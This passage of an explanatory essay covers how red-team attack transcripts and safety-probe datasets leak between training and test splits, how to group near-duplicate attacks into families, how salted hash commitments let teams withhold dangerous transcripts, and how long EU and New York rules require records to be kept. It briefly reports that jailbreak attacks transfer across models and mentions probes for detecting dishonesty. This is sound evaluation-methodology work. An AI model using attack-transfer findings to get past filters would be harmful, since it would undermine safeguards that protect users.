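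In *Refnd* (2026), two models predicted a property of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. With a random split, their predictions had correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 with the true values. Both correlations fell to about 0.51 when related peptides were kept together, and the more complex model's apparent advantage disappeared.

There is less evidence from AI safety, but the fault occurs there too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. Short or formulaic replies had produced identical data points, and some of these appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could score well by matching them. The researchers fixed this by keeping each group of duplicates in the same set.

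Some benchmark designers keep related items out of opposite splits from the start. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes over two turns. It groups its test items into families that share an underlying trap, and assigns 18 families from each subject to the development set and 42 to the test set.

These studies don't show how much leakage has inflated the published scores of attack filters, but the competition data suggests it could be a lot. With a random 80/20 split, the cluster of 63 near-copies would stay entirely on one side less than once in a million tries. Splitting by target model wouldn't help much either, because people reuse attacks across models. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

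A family label covers only the copies that somebody recorded, so the team should also search for conversations with similar wording and merge their families. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, all three belong in one family, even if X and Z look different.

Hashes alone are a poor way to do this search. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined classifiers that look for signs of malware in a picture made from a program's file. In one benchmark, two apps had different SHA-256 hashes but produced identical pictures, and the published split put them on opposite sides. The search needs to find items that are the same to the classifier, even if their hashes differ. For a text filter, these might include two transcripts that differ only in capitalization.

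### Withholding text without losing the ancestry

Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, and others contain personal data. Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this by giving different groups different access. They published their testing software without the attacks, along with 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the UK and US government institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested on the full set without seeing the attacks.

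A red team can likewise publish the structure of a conversation and withhold the text. Readers would see that C has six turns, that five came from B, and that M1 wrote five of the replies. They could count families and split the data correctly. But they would have to trust the team about the links unless it also published evidence they could check.

An outsider can sometimes work out a message from its ordinary text hash by guessing, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. If the message might be "Continue" or "Yes, go on", the outsider can hash a list of common messages and look for a match. If it's a known template with a ten-digit phone number in it, there are ten billion possibilities. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so it would find the number within seconds. A long, original prompt is much harder to guess, but anybody who already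 has a copy can hash it to confirm that the team used it.

The team can stop this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. Let r be a secret random value of 256 bits, with the other symbols as in the earlier formula for the lineage hash:

- commitment: K(m) = H(r, exact text of m)
- lineage hash: L(m) = H(K(m), role of m, pseudonym of m's author, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

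As long as r stays secret, an outsider who guesses the text still can't check the guess, because there are too many possible values of r to try. Websites often store a random "salt" beside each hashed password, which prevents an attacker from using one precomputed list against every user, but an attacker who has the salt can still guess a weak password.

The lineage hash has to use the commitment too. If it used the ordinary text hash, an outsider could guess a message, compute its lineage hash from the other public fields and compare the result.

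Each new message should get its own r, so that two operators who both write "Continue" don't get matching commitments. An exact copy can keep the value of its source. The copy of M1's partial answer in C then has the same commitment as the original in B, and outsiders can see that Carla didn't change it. The published record for that reply might look like this:

```
message:       C5-reply
role:          model
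origin:        copied from another target (M1)
source:        B5-reply
family:        A
commitment:    same as B5-reply
lineage hash:  published
text:          withheld, available to approved reviewers
```

Anyone can now recompute the lineage hashes and confirm that the published links are consistent. A reviewer with permission to read one message receives its text and its r, recomputes the commitment and compares it with the published one, without needing to see the rest of the conversation. If the two commitments match, the team hasn't changed the text since publishing the commitment. The check can't show whether the team labelled the author correctly.

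To remove a person's name from a message, the team can publish a version with a placeholder, label it "edited" and list the original as its source. If the team later has to delete the original, it should also destroy that message's r. The commitment remains in the chain, so later lineage hashes still work, but nobody can use it to test a guess about the name.

The other fields need a careful read before publication, because an objective or a converter's settings can reveal as much as the prompt would have.

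### How long the law requires records to last

A commitment is of little use once the team has lost the text and the random value, so both need a retention period. The law sets a minimum period for some developers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to document their model evaluations, including the methods and results, and to keep those records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

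*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, and that the Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Under the new version, developers must publish certain safety documents but may remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Where possible, they must describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Older summaries may give a different period because the original text, from the New York State Senate, required large developers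 to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

A company could probably meet these duties without recording that C began as a fork of A, since the duties cover evaluations and published documents rather than individual conversations. But if C supports a result in one of those documents, the company may have to explain that result years later, when Ana, Ben and Carla have left and M2 is no longer available. The company should therefore keep C's sources, the withheld text and the random values for at least as long as it keeps the document.
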